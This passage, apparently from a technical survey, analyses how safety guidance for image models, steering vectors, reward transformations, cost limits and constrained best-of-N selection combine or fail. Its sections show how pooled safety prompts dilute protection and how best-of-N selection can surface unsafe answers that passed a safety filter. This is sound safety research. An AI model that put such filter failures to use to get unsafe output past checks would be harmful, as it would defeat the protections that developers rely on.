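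The same normalisers can be used to correct samples from the local product. The sampler generates M complete answers from the local product and starts with the first. It then goes through the others in order, and each new answer x' replaces the current answer x with probability min(1, ρ(x') / ρ(x)). This is a Metropolis test in which every proposal is a new answer. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for any M, the result is at least as close to the global product as an answer chosen from the same M with probabilities proportional to ρ.

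In the mathematics test, using 17 candidates raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and shortened answers by 16 to 42 tokens. A majority vote among the same candidates was another 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate, although it does not target the product.

With three candidates generated in parallel, responses took 16% to 20% longer, but the total amount of generated text roughly tripled. The number of candidates needed grows quickly with the length of the answer. For answers made of many independent repetitions of a simple choice, the number is roughly the exponential of KL(p_global ‖ q), and this divergence grows in proportion to length. A divergence of 10 requires about 22,000 candidates. Even a selection rule with exact access to both distributions would need this many, because it can only return an answer that the local sampler has produced.

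## Safety corrections that interfere with one another

Safety guidance for image models pushes samples away from harmful concepts such as nudity or bloodshed. A developer usually wants to block several kinds of harm, but Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Collides* that a longer list of forbidden concepts can give much less protection than a shorter one.

### Pushing a sample away from a concept

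Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, extended classifier-free guidance with a safety prompt S, which names what the image should not contain. At each step, the network predicts the noise three times: without a prompt, with the user's prompt c, and with the safety prompt. The sampler combines the predictions as

ε̄ = ε(x_t) + s · [ε(x_t | c) − ε(x_t) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(x_t | S) − ε(x_t)]

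where s is the ordinary guidance strength. Adding the bracket in γ would guide the sample towards images that match the safety prompt, so subtracting it guides the sample away from them.

The factor μ has a separate entry for each value in the image's compressed representation. Where ε(x_t | c) − ε(x_t | S) is below a threshold, the entry is the size of this difference multiplied by a scale and capped at 1. Elsewhere it is zero. (The printed formula has a maximum where the accompanying text describes a cap.) Schramowski and colleagues recommend scales from 100 to 3,000. At 100, a difference of 0.01 already reaches the cap, so μ works almost like a switch. The correction starts only after a warm-up period, which preserves the image's composition, and a momentum term strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction.

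If μ were constant, this would be summed guidance with weight s on the user's prompt and −s · μ on the safety prompt, and its target would be a weighted product distribution. Because μ varies between positions and steps, the method has no such fixed target. Researchers therefore judge it by how many harmful images remain.

The default safety prompt is a list of 20 terms, including "hate", "violence", "nudity", "drug use" and "theft". The network returns one noise prediction for the whole list.

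Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, correct the text embedding instead, meaning the vectors that represent the user's prompt inside the model. They put the vectors of forbidden phrases into the columns of a matrix C and compute

P = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

Multiplying a vector by I − P, where I is the identity matrix, removes the vector's component in the span of the forbidden phrases' directions. For example, if the only forbidden direction is (1, 0), the vector (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0, 0.6).

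SAFREE applies this projection only to suspicious tokens. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the others, and measures the distance from this average to the forbidden subspace. If the distance is more than 1% above the mean distance found by leaving out each of the other tokens, the omitted token was probably bringing the prompt closer to a forbidden concept. The method projects that token's vector, then projects the result back into a space built from the prompt so that the model can still interpret it.

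### More categories, less protection

Xiang and colleagues divided the 20 terms into seven categories and varied which of them went into the safety prompt. They used Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from a safety benchmark. They checked the images from the sexual prompts with an automatic nudity detector and those from the violent prompts with a broader classifier of inappropriate images. The table gives the percentage of harmful images.

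| Safety prompt | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

For sexual prompts, the matching category removed nearly all harmful images, while the full list achieved only 29% of that reduction. For violent prompts, the full list achieved 84% of the matching category's reduction. Every category reduced violent images, and "hate" and "sexual content" together reduced them more than either did alone. Adding categories can therefore help when none of them matches the prompt exactly.

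Xiang and colleagues call the problem "harmful conflict" and say that reducing one harm may amplify another. The evidence for amplification is weaker than the evidence for lost protection. The "hate" prompt raised the rate of sexual images by 5.2 percentage points, which is about 1.8 standard errors if each prompt produced one image and the two sets of images are independent. The rate rose by a similar amount with SAFREE, to 72.6%, but with the newer Stable Diffusion 3 it fell slightly, from 51.0% without guidance to 50.2%.

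The wording of the list also matters. Xiang and colleagues repeated the test on sexual prompts with only the seven category names, and with 42 more detailed terms.

| Safety prompt | 20 default terms | 7 category names | 42 detailed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 18.6 | 28.2 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 42.9 | 25.8 |

With the detailed terms, using seven categories worked slightly better than using two, so the number of categories does not determine the damage. The damage also depends on the model. With Stable Diffusion 3 and the default terms, 18.2% of images were harmful with the full list, compared with 7.8% with the matching category.

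### Dilution, cancellation and a wrong direction

Two vectors can illustrate several reasons why a correction fails. Let s = (1, 0) be the correction that removes sexual content, and let h be a correction of the same length for hate. If the two harms involve separate features of the image, h might be at right angles to s, as (0, 1) is. If the two corrections partly oppose each other, h might be (−0.6, 0.8). The table shows how far each combination moves the sample along s, where 1 is the full correction for sexual content.

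| Correction applied | h at right angles | h partly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| s alone | 1 | 1 |
| h alone | 0 | −0.6 |
| Sum, s + h | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average, (s + h) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Combining safety corrections can dilute them, so that each has less effect than it would alone. If the correction for sexual content is at right angles to another correction, averaging the two halves it, even though the other correction doesn't oppose it. With seven categories at right angles to one another, averaging would leave each correction at a seventh of its strength. Doubling the average of two corrections gives their sum, which restores both to full strength.

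Cancellation occurs when the corrections oppose each other, even if they are added at full strength. Larger weights can compensate unless the directions are exactly opposite. In the example, 2.5 · s + 2.5 · h = (1, 2) gives each harm its full correction, but the combined vector is more than twice as long as either correction and would disturb the image more.

A safety correction can fail on its own if its direction is wrong for the image. Applying h alone to a sexual image does nothing when h is at right angles to the direction that would correct it, and makes the image worse when the two directions are opposed. Raising the strength would not help in either case.

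The single-category rows in Xiang and colleagues' results show the effect of a wrong direction. The combined rows are consistent with dilution, because the sampler derives one direction from one long prompt. They do not show that adding separate terms at full strength would fail. Testing that would require predicting the noise for each category and summing the resulting corrections, and the study does not report such a comparison.

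If the network treated the list as "any of these harms", a long prompt would not have to dilute the correction. Under the rule for "or" described earlier, a sexual image would still receive mostly the sexual correction. The rate of 48.8% suggests that the network does not treat the list this way, perhaps because few training captions list 20 harms.

Xiang and colleagues also present geometric evidence for cancellation, but it is ambiguous. They measure how much of each category's direction the combined direction retains. Their formula simplifies to the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it ignores the length of the correction. In the example with right angles, s + h retains the whole correction for sexual content, but its cosine with s is only 0.71. They also plot the category directions in three dimensions using principal component analysis. This technique normally subtracts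 the average vector first, which can make similar directions appear to oppose each other. Even real opposition would not establish sampling error, because that depends on how the inner product of the guidance terms varies between samples.

The results with SAFREE suggest another cause. On sexual prompts, the harmful rate was 32.6% when SAFREE used only the matching category and 63.0% when it used all seven. If each term has its own column in C, adding columns cannot cancel anything, because projecting out a larger subspace also removes everything in the smaller one. The loss must then come from another part of the method. For example, a larger subspace changes all the distances that SAFREE uses to find suspicious tokens, so SAFREE may miss the token that matters. Projecting the result back into the prompt's space can also restore part of what the first projection removed.

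An image can be free of all seven harms, so none of these failures is a trade-off between kinds of safety. A combined safety prompt fails mainly because the developer has specified the wrong thing to avoid, which is closer to a target error than to a trade-off.

### Choosing one category at each step

Xiang and colleagues' remedy, conflict-aware adaptive safety guidance, keeps the categories separate. At each denoising step, the version for Safe Latent Diffusion works as follows:

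1. Predict the noise for each category's keywords and subtract the prediction without a prompt. This gives one direction g_i per category.
2. Compute the direction g_c for the user's prompt in the same way.
3. Find the category whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to g_c.
4. Apply the usual safety correction using only that category's keywords.

The version for SAFREE chooses the category whose subspace accounts for the largest part of the prompt's embedding and projects out only that subspace. The table shows the percentage of generated images that were harmful for each of four collections of harmful prompts.

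| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | 42.2 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 |
| SAFREE, all categories | 20.0 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 14.2 |
| SAFREE, one category at a time | 18.9 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, all categories | 12.7 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, one category at a time | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 |

The remedy improved both methods on every collection. With Safe Latent Diffusion, standard measures of image quality on harmless prompts hardly changed, but the network must make a prediction for every category, so with seven categories the time per image rose from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds. The remedy added negligible time to SAFREE.

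The largest gain, 15.4 percentage points on T2VSafetyBench, depends partly on the default keywords. When Xiang and colleagues replaced them with synonyms, the harmful rate of ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion fell from 25.2% to 14.8%, and the remedy's rate was 10.6%. The synonyms alone therefore achieved about two thirds of the original gain.

They also tested whether the category has to change during sampling. In one variant, the language model GPT-4o read the prompt and chose a category once, before sampling began. This left 12.3% of images harmful on T2VSafetyBench, close to the remedy's 9.8%, but 20.1% on Unsafe Diffusion, which is worse than using the full list. Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference to misclassified prompts and to changes in the relevant category during denoising, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

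The rule has a weakness when an image contains two harms. Suppose a noisy image is developing both nudity and blood, with cosines of 0.50 for sexual content and 0.48 for violence. The sampler corrects only the nudity at that step. If the two corrections are partly opposed, as in the example above, correcting the nudity also pushes the image towards violence. The sampler may switch to correcting the violence once the nudity weakens, but by then it may have settled much of the image's content. Xiang and colleagues report results by collection and by category, but no separate test of prompts that call for two harms. Adding all the category corrections, with a limit on their total length, would be a useful comparison. It would need no further network predictions, since the remedy already computes every direction.

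### Interference between steering vectors

Developers can also combine corrections inside a language model. A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average internal activations on text that has a trait and on text that lacks it. Adding the vector to the activations at some layer while the model writes tends to strengthen the trait. Unlike the guidance terms described earlier, a steering vector is not a difference of log-probabilities, and the later layers transform it in complicated ways. A sum of steering vectors therefore does not target a product distribution, but the vectors can still dilute or oppose one another.

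In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested steering vectors for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions, on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They applied two vectors at once and had a language model score trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100. The table gives the change in the average trait score from using each vector alone, then the coherence score.

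| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, after removing overlap | −28.5, 36.8 | −15.7, 56.0 |
| Each vector at its own layer | −26.6, 40.5 | −18.9, 47.7 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | −29.9, 47.9 | −19.9, 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | −40.1, 97.0 | −25.7, 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | −20.1, 75.9 | −22.7, 87.6 |

Every method weakened the traits, but apparently for different reasons. The researchers had tuned each vector for the strongest trait expression that kept coherence at 75 or above. This left little room for further loss of coherence, so combining two vectors at full strength made the text incoherent. Averaging unit vectors kept the text coherent but diluted each trait. As the researchers averaged more vectors, up to four, coherence rose and trait expression fell, which is consistent with dilution. The first three methods are identical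 for pairs of traits whose best layers differ, so the table provides little evidence about whether removing overlap helps.

Steering vectors can also carry unwanted traits. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat warm but not sycophantic, as a model used for psychotherapy should be.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
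|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both | 51.5 | 30.0 |

Used alone, the vector that reduces sycophancy lowered the warmth score by 35 points, and the warmth vector raised it by 4.5. If these effects simply added up, using both vectors would give a score of 31.0, close to the measured 30.0. The low warmth score therefore comes mainly from the sycophancy vector itself, rather than from an interaction between the two.

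Ogasawara and colleagues report that giving each trait its own axis before steering raised the combined warmth score to 42.0 and left sycophancy unchanged. However, moving a fixed distance along each new axis and converting back gives x + δ_1 · u_1 + δ_2 · u_2, where x is the original activation, u_1 and u_2 are the original vectors, and δ_1 and δ_2 are the distances. This is ordinary vector addition, so the improvement probably comes from different step sizes. Another version reached 43.0 with a different operation, setting each coordinate to a target value instead of moving it a fixed distance.

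They also measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the strength of another trait's vector. For pairs whose vectors had cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, the average standard deviation was 1.51. For wealth-seeking and short-sightedness, whose vectors were almost at right angles, it was 0.57 in one direction and 0.32 in the other. The variation is only loosely related to the cosine, since one pair with a cosine of 0.30 reached 1.29.

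*MAT-Steer*, the method in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025), learns gates that activate only the steering vectors relevant to each token, and it penalises overlap between vectors during training. This resembles choosing one harm category at a time, except that several vectors can be active together, so the method can address more than one problem at once.

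Results in *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) suggest that removing geometric interference may not be enough. The researchers steered three models towards conversational tones and measured the share of requested tones that became stronger. With ordinary vector addition, this share fell from 93–97% for one tone to 47–56% for two and 35–40% for three. Their own method, which rotates activations within a subspace shared by all the tones, reached 53–67% for two and 39–48% for three. These figures are from the paper's table. Its text gives lower values for several settings, so the decline is more reliable than the exact numbers. Some of the remaining failures may be real trade-offs. For example, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, and the researchers defined an expert answer partly by its technical detail and references to research, which are hard to fit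 into a very short answer.

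## Choosing between weighted sums, joint requirements and limits

Even a perfect sampler can leave target error, because the product distribution may not be what the developer wants. The product distribution comes from adding rewards, so a large gain on one objective can make up for a loss on another. Some developers want that, but others want answers that are good in every respect, or want to keep harm below a limit. These aims lead to different target distributions.

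### How helpfulness can outweigh a safety loss

The earlier question asked how much gas a given quantity of bleach can release and at what concentration the gas injures people. Suppose the reference model gives each of three answers equally often, β is one, and two reward models assign these invented scores.

| Answer | Safety reward | Helpfulness reward | Sum | Share of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
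| Full figures | −1.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 56% |
| General explanation without figures | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 31% |
| Refusal | 4.6 | −2.9 | 1.7 | 13% |

The answer with full figures has by far the worst safety reward, but its helpfulness reward more than makes up for it. If better writing raised that helpfulness reward from 4.6 to 6.9, the answer's share would rise to 93%, although it would be no safer.

The units of each reward matter as much as the weights. Doubling every score from the helpfulness model would leave the ranking of the answers unchanged, but the full figures would account for 99% of the product. The same problem arises when the objectives are aligned models. Over a whole answer, a model's guidance terms add up to r_i / β_i plus a constant, where β_i is the value used to train that model. Halving β_i in training therefore doubles the model's influence when a developer combines it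 with others.

In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect during generation. Their system proposes seven candidate continuations at each step and scores them with three small add-on models, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They show that an objective's influence on the ranking is its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores among the candidates. The typical standard deviations were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, harmlessness would therefore have just over half the influence and honesty only about 9%.

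To correct this, they subtract each objective's mean score across the seven candidates and divide by the standard deviation. Without this step, the honesty score fell by 0.25 and the quality score by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while safety hardly changed. This matches the predicted order, but the test switched off all normalisation in the system, which also let another part of the selection rule outweigh the three objectives by a factor of about 500. Unequal spreads may therefore explain only some of the loss.

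Normalising within each batch can also amplify noise. If all seven candidates are equally safe, their safety scores differ only by noise, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation gives that noise as much influence as a real difference in helpfulness. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which trains a medical model on several rewards, instead computes each reward's mean and standard deviation once and keeps them fixed. A fixed scale suits sampling better because the product distribution then doesn't change with every batch. Rescaling each reward by its minimum and maximum also gives a fixed scale, but the developer has to know that range in advance, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out.

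### Requiring every property at once

A developer who wants answers to be both safe and helpful can change the rewards before adding them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a change from the way developers usually train reward models. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y':

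P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is called the sigmoid. Wang and colleagues choose a reference answer for each prompt and call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to the reference answer. Writing r_ref for the reference answer's reward gives

P(good | y) = σ(r(y) − r_ref)

The developer wants the answers that the reference model would give, restricted to good ones. By Bayes' rule, their distribution is

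p(y | good) ∝ p_ref(y) · P(good | y)

This is a tilted distribution with β = 1 if the reward is the logarithm of P(good | y). The transformed reward is therefore log σ(r(y) − r_ref). For several properties, suppose the judgements are independent once the prompt and the answer are fixed. The probability that the answer is good on all of them is then the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

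log P(good on every property | y) = Σ log σ(r_i(y) − r_i,ref)

The developer centres each reward on its reference value, applies the log-sigmoid and adds the results. When β is not 1, the tilt raises the joint probability to the power 1/β.

If the rewards in the table are already centred, the full figures have a 20% chance of being judged safe and a 99% chance of being judged helpful. The chances are 90% and 60% for the general explanation, and 99% and 5% for the refusal. Multiplying the two chances for each response gives 0.20, 0.54 and 0.05. The general explanation now has 69% of the probability, and the full figures fall from 56% to 25%.

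The change comes from the shape of the log-sigmoid. Far below the reference value, it follows the original reward closely, so a very unsafe answer still receives a large penalty. Above the reference value, it levels off. An answer as helpful as the reference answer has a 50% chance of being judged good, so further improvement can at most double its weight when β is one. In a single-reward example from Wang and colleagues, raising the chance of beating the reference answer from 99% to 99.9% multiplies an answer's weight by 10 under the original reward, but by only 1.01 after the transformation. The levelling off also leaves a model less to gain from exploiting errors in very high scores.

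The independence assumption applies to raters' judgements of one fixed answer, so helpful answers can still be more or less safe than unhelpful ones overall. It fails if, for instance, an ambiguous sentence leads the same rater to misjudge both its helpfulness and its safety, or if two criteria overlap, in which case the sum counts the shared part twice. The assumption would hold automatically if the answer fully determined every judgement.

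Adding transformed rewards makes it harder, but still possible, for a high score on one objective to offset a low score on another. If the reference model never produced the general explanation, the full figures would take 79% of the distribution and the refusal 21%, because the refusal is even less likely to count as helpful than the full figures are to count as safe. The reference values also act as weights. A low reference value for helpfulness puts most answers on the flat part of the curve, so the choice between them depends on safety. Because the result is still a product of tilts, summed guidance fails to match it for the same reasons as before.

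*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking recommendations, uses a similar rule. It combines normalised scores in a weighted geometric mean, so a low score on any objective lowers the total. It also sets a small minimum for each score, because a single zero would otherwise make the total zero. The paper notes that the rule does not guarantee an improvement on every objective.

Wang and colleagues tested their transformation mainly in training. They fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning on separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, using Anthropic's public preference data. They counted an answer as a success if it beat the starting model's median answer on both properties. The sum of transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum of the original rewards at every distance from the starting model, and produced answers with more balanced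 scores. Centring alone made no difference, and the log-sigmoid without centring made results worse.

They also tried best-of-N selection, which draws N complete answers from the reference model and returns the one that scores highest. With up to 191 answers, the transformed sum again did better. Best-of-N involves no training, so the gain does not depend on how well reinforcement learning optimises a particular reward. But a larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged whether answers succeeded, and it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Neither test added guidance terms at each step, so the results support the choice of target but don't show how well such guidance would sample from it.

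### Turning a limit on harm into a weight

Safety can also enter as a limit. The developer maximises helpfulness and allows only so much harm on average:

maximise E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ p_ref), subject to E_π[c(y)] ≤ τ

The cost c(y) is high for harmful answers, and τ is the limit. Chittepu and colleagues solve this problem for sampling with a method they call Lagrangian reward augmentation. It charges a price λ for each unit of cost and adds that charge to the reward:

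r_λ(y) = r(y) − λ · c(y)

For any fixed λ, the best distribution is the reference model tilted by exp(r_λ / β). This is a product distribution in which λ is the weight on safety. To find the right λ, they minimise the dual function

g(λ) = β · E_x[log E_ref exp(r_λ(y) / β)] + λ · τ, for λ ≥ 0

The outer average is over prompts x, and the inner average is over the reference model's answers. The slope of g at λ is τ minus the average cost under the tilted distribution. The slope never decreases, because its derivative is the variance of the cost divided by β, so a binary search can find the minimum. If the average cost is already within the limit at λ = 0, the minimum is at λ = 0. Otherwise, the average cost at the minimum equals the limit.

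In the bleach example, suppose the cost is the chance that an answer is unsafe, which is 80%, 10% and 1% for the three answers. With helpfulness as the only reward, the model would give the full figures 98% of the time, for an average cost of 79%. Limiting the average cost to 15% requires a λ of about 9.4, and the model then gives the full figures 8% of the time and the general explanation 85% of the time. If the helpfulness scores double, λ must rise to 15.6 to meet the same limit, and the share of full figures falls only slightly, to about 7%. With fixed weights, the same doubling raised that share from 56% to 99%. A limit therefore corrects for the scale of the helpfulness reward, as long as the developer recalibrates λ.

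Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. To be cautious, they repeated the estimate on 10,000 resampled versions of this data and took a value near the upper end of the results. They also prove that the estimate approaches the correct λ as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but their error bound is of little practical use. The average cost can only lie between −1 and 1 if rewards, costs and λ never exceed one, yet even then, with β equal to one, the bound's error term for that cost is above 300 at 20 answers per prompt.

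The table shows the calibrated λ for several limits, using best-of-20 selection with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Lower costs indicate safer responses.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not reachable |

The selected answers met every limit that the model could reach. The derivation does not guarantee this, because best-of-20 picks the highest score instead of sampling from the tilted distribution. In the last rows, the weight on safety, λ, rises steeply as the limit approaches what the model can do. It grows tenfold between the fourth and fifth rows for an improvement of 0.14.

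With a limit of −4, this method scored best on separate reward and cost models among methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Safe RLHF, which trains the model under the same kind of limit, scored better still. The result was less clear when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, because its ratings of best-of-20 barely changed whether λ was zero, calibrated or too high. Chittepu and colleagues point out that GPT's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73 across methods, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models' scores. They conclude that both of GPT's ratings reflect general quality. That is plausible, but λ might also mostly change features that affect only the learned models' scores.

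Three methods that apply the calibrated reward token by token produced answers that the reward model scored as less helpful than those of the unaligned starting model. For these methods, λ is only a heuristic because they do not sample from the tilted distribution over whole answers.

### What a limit on the average allows

A limit on average risk does not rule out individual risky answers. In the example, 8% of answers still contain the full figures. Averaging over prompts weakens the protection further. If one request in ten resembles the bleach question and the others carry no risk, a limit of 5% over all requests allows an average risk of 50% on the dangerous ones. More than half of the answers to the bleach question would then contain the full figures.

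A limit on the average learned cost also lets low-cost answers offset high-cost ones. If nine answers have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −4, which meets the limit in the Llama experiment. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling only the expected cost can miss rare but severe failures. They set the limit at −4 for Llama but at 0.8 for Qwen, based on each starting model's cost. These numbers have no fixed meaning, because a cost model trained on comparisons has no natural zero.

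Average limits suit some other problems. Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference*, use them to divide transmission power among wireless users who interfere with one another. No single allocation can serve everyone, but alternating between allocations can give each user an adequate average rate.

Their method adjusts λ while a diffusion model generates a group of samples that share it. Each step works as follows:

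1. Denoise every sample a little, using the score that belongs to the current λ.
2. Estimate the finished samples and calculate how far they exceed the limit on average.
3. Raise λ in proportion to that excess, or lower it if the samples are within the limit, but never below zero.

A single network takes λ as an input and learns the score of the noised combined distribution. For a fixed λ, this avoids the error that comes from adding separately noised guidance terms. Because λ changes during sampling, the sampler does not follow one exact denoising process. Hadou and colleagues prove that its output still approaches that of a sampler that uses the best λ from the start, apart from errors due to the learned scores, the discrete steps and the estimates of finished samples.

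In a simulated network of 200 users, adding limits raised the share who received the required rate from 85.6% to 95.5% and lowered the average rate from 2.96 to 2.80. Fixing λ at its final value instead of updating it led to more total shortfall. The method also adapted to required rates other than the one used in training. The other tests used mixtures of Gaussians and investment portfolios, and none involved safety. For images, a shared average limit would have the weakness described above, because each user receives one image, and harmless images sent to other people don't make a harmful one safer.

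### Limits on every token

A stricter approach applies the limit at every token. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability V that the finished answer will be safe if the reference model continues from the current text. The sampler discards every token that would bring V below a threshold c and renormalises the probabilities of the rest. By contrast, a tilt by exp(λ · V) changes the probabilities of all tokens, even when they would all lead to a safe answer.

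With an exact V, any threshold above zero would exclude every unsafe answer, provided the prompt starts above the threshold. V is an average over the possible next tokens, so at least one of them always keeps V at or above its current value. When the answer is complete, V is 0 or 1, and only 1 passes. The threshold determines how early the filter intervenes and how often it interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway.

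Einbinder and colleagues derive a bound on that interference. Among safe answers to a prompt, the odds of harm, (1 − V) / V, stay the same on average from one token to the next. A quantity that is never negative and behaves this way rarely climbs far above its starting value. If the reference model answers the prompt safely with probability p, the chance that the filter disturbs a safe answer is therefore at most

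[c / (1 − c)] · [(1 − p) / p]

For p = 0.9, this is 2.8% with a threshold of 0.2 and 11% with a threshold of 0.5.

In practice, a small network estimates V from the language model's internal activations, so the guarantees no longer hold exactly. Developers can restore the limit on interference by choosing c on a set of known safe answers, but they can't restore the guarantee of safety this way. On one dataset, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5%, while the exponential tilt raised it to 90.5%. Estimation errors should affect the filter less than the tilt, because an error matters to the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold. When the researchers added noise to the estimates, the filter did better than the tilt in 14 of 15 settings. However, the language model that judged the results also supplied the training labels for V.

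Einbinder and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each objective as an extension, but they did not test it. Even with exact estimates, this could leave no permitted tokens, because the tokens that keep the safety value above its threshold may all put the helpfulness value below its own.

### When the safety scorer makes mistakes

Developers can also filter complete answers. Constrained best-of-N draws N answers, discards those that a safety model rejects and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show that drawing more answers can make this procedure less safe. They call it "safety hacking" when the selected answer passes the safety model but is unsafe.

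Two things have to happen. The safety model must accept some unsafe answers, and the reward model must rank one of them above all the accepted safe ones. For a reward level t, let A(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, accepted and scores above t, and let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe answer. The chance of safety hacking is at least

(1 − A(t))^N − (1 − A(t) − B(t))^N

This is the probability that no accepted safe answer scores above t while at least one accepted unsafe answer does. Reversing the roles gives an upper bound:

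1 − (1 − B(t))^N + (1 − A(t) − B(t))^N

Both bounds hold for every level t, so one can choose the level that gives the tightest bound. Suppose no safe answer scores above some level, but 1% of all draws are unsafe answers that are accepted and score above it. The chance of safety hacking is then at least 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500.

More generally, the chance approaches one if, as N grows, there are reward levels t at which the expected number of accepted safe answers, N · A(t), goes to zero while the expected number of accepted unsafe ones, N · B(t), grows without limit. Unsafe answers can be rare and have low rewards on average, as long as they dominate among the very highest scores. This happens, for example, if the reward model's errors are Gaussian with a larger spread on unsafe answers than on safe ones, and the true rewards stay within a fixed range.

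The procedure can return an unsafe answer even when both models are accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which both models have small average errors, but one draw in 1,000 is an unsafe answer that is accepted and given a slightly inflated reward. With 3,000 draws, the procedure returns an unsafe answer 95% of the time.

They also tested the effect on 714 harmful prompts, with up to 256 answers each from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard filtered the answers, and a separate classifier judged which of the selected answers were unsafe.

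| Reward model | Unsafe, 1 draw | Unsafe, best of 256 | No safe answer accepted | Unsafe answer outranked safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns split the best-of-256 rate by cause, with small differences due to rounding. Both rows used the same answers and filter, so the reward model alone determined whether more draws helped or hurt. With Beaver, the rate rose but stayed far below the near-certainty that the theory predicts as N grows without limit.

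As a remedy, Wachi and colleagues propose sampling from the accepted answers instead of taking the best one. They clip the rewards to a range of width S and weight each answer by the amount by which its reward exceeds a cutoff, divided by a constant β. If a fraction κ of accepted answers is unsafe, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

κ + √[(S / β) · κ · (1 − κ)]

This bound does not grow with N. In a simulation with κ = 2.5%, S = 4 and β = 1, the bound is 34%, but the measured rate stayed below 2.5%, while best-of-N reached 99.96% with 8,192 draws. The remedy cannot remove unsafe answers that the filter has accepted, and it isn't always safer than best-of-N. With the Skywork reward model, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-256.

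Sampling from a tilted distribution gives similar protection. If the rewards span a range S, the tilt can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(S / β), however much computation the developer uses to sample accurately. In best-of-N the maximum is N, so each additional draw raises the limit on how much more likely a rare error can become.

### The case for weights and the case for limits

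The main advantage of weighted sums is that they are easy to change without retraining. Karmakar and colleagues could change their weights in 0.05 milliseconds, although scoring the candidates slowed generation from 24.5 to 2.1 tokens per second. Matters of taste, such as formality, have no obvious limit to set, but a user can adjust a weight until the answers look right.

However, adjusting a weight may have little effect. When Karmakar and colleagues tried seven sets of weights, the correlation between an objective's weight and its score was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 reached by two of the mixed settings.

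A weighted sum can also fail to select a good compromise, whatever the weights, when the system returns the highest-scoring answer instead of sampling. Suppose the general explanation in the bleach example had a helpfulness reward of 0 instead of 0.4. It would beat the full figures only if safety had more than 56% of the weight, and the refusal only if safety had less than 55%, so no weights would put it first. A rule that discards answers with less than a 50% chance of being safe, and then picks the most helpful of the rest, would select it.

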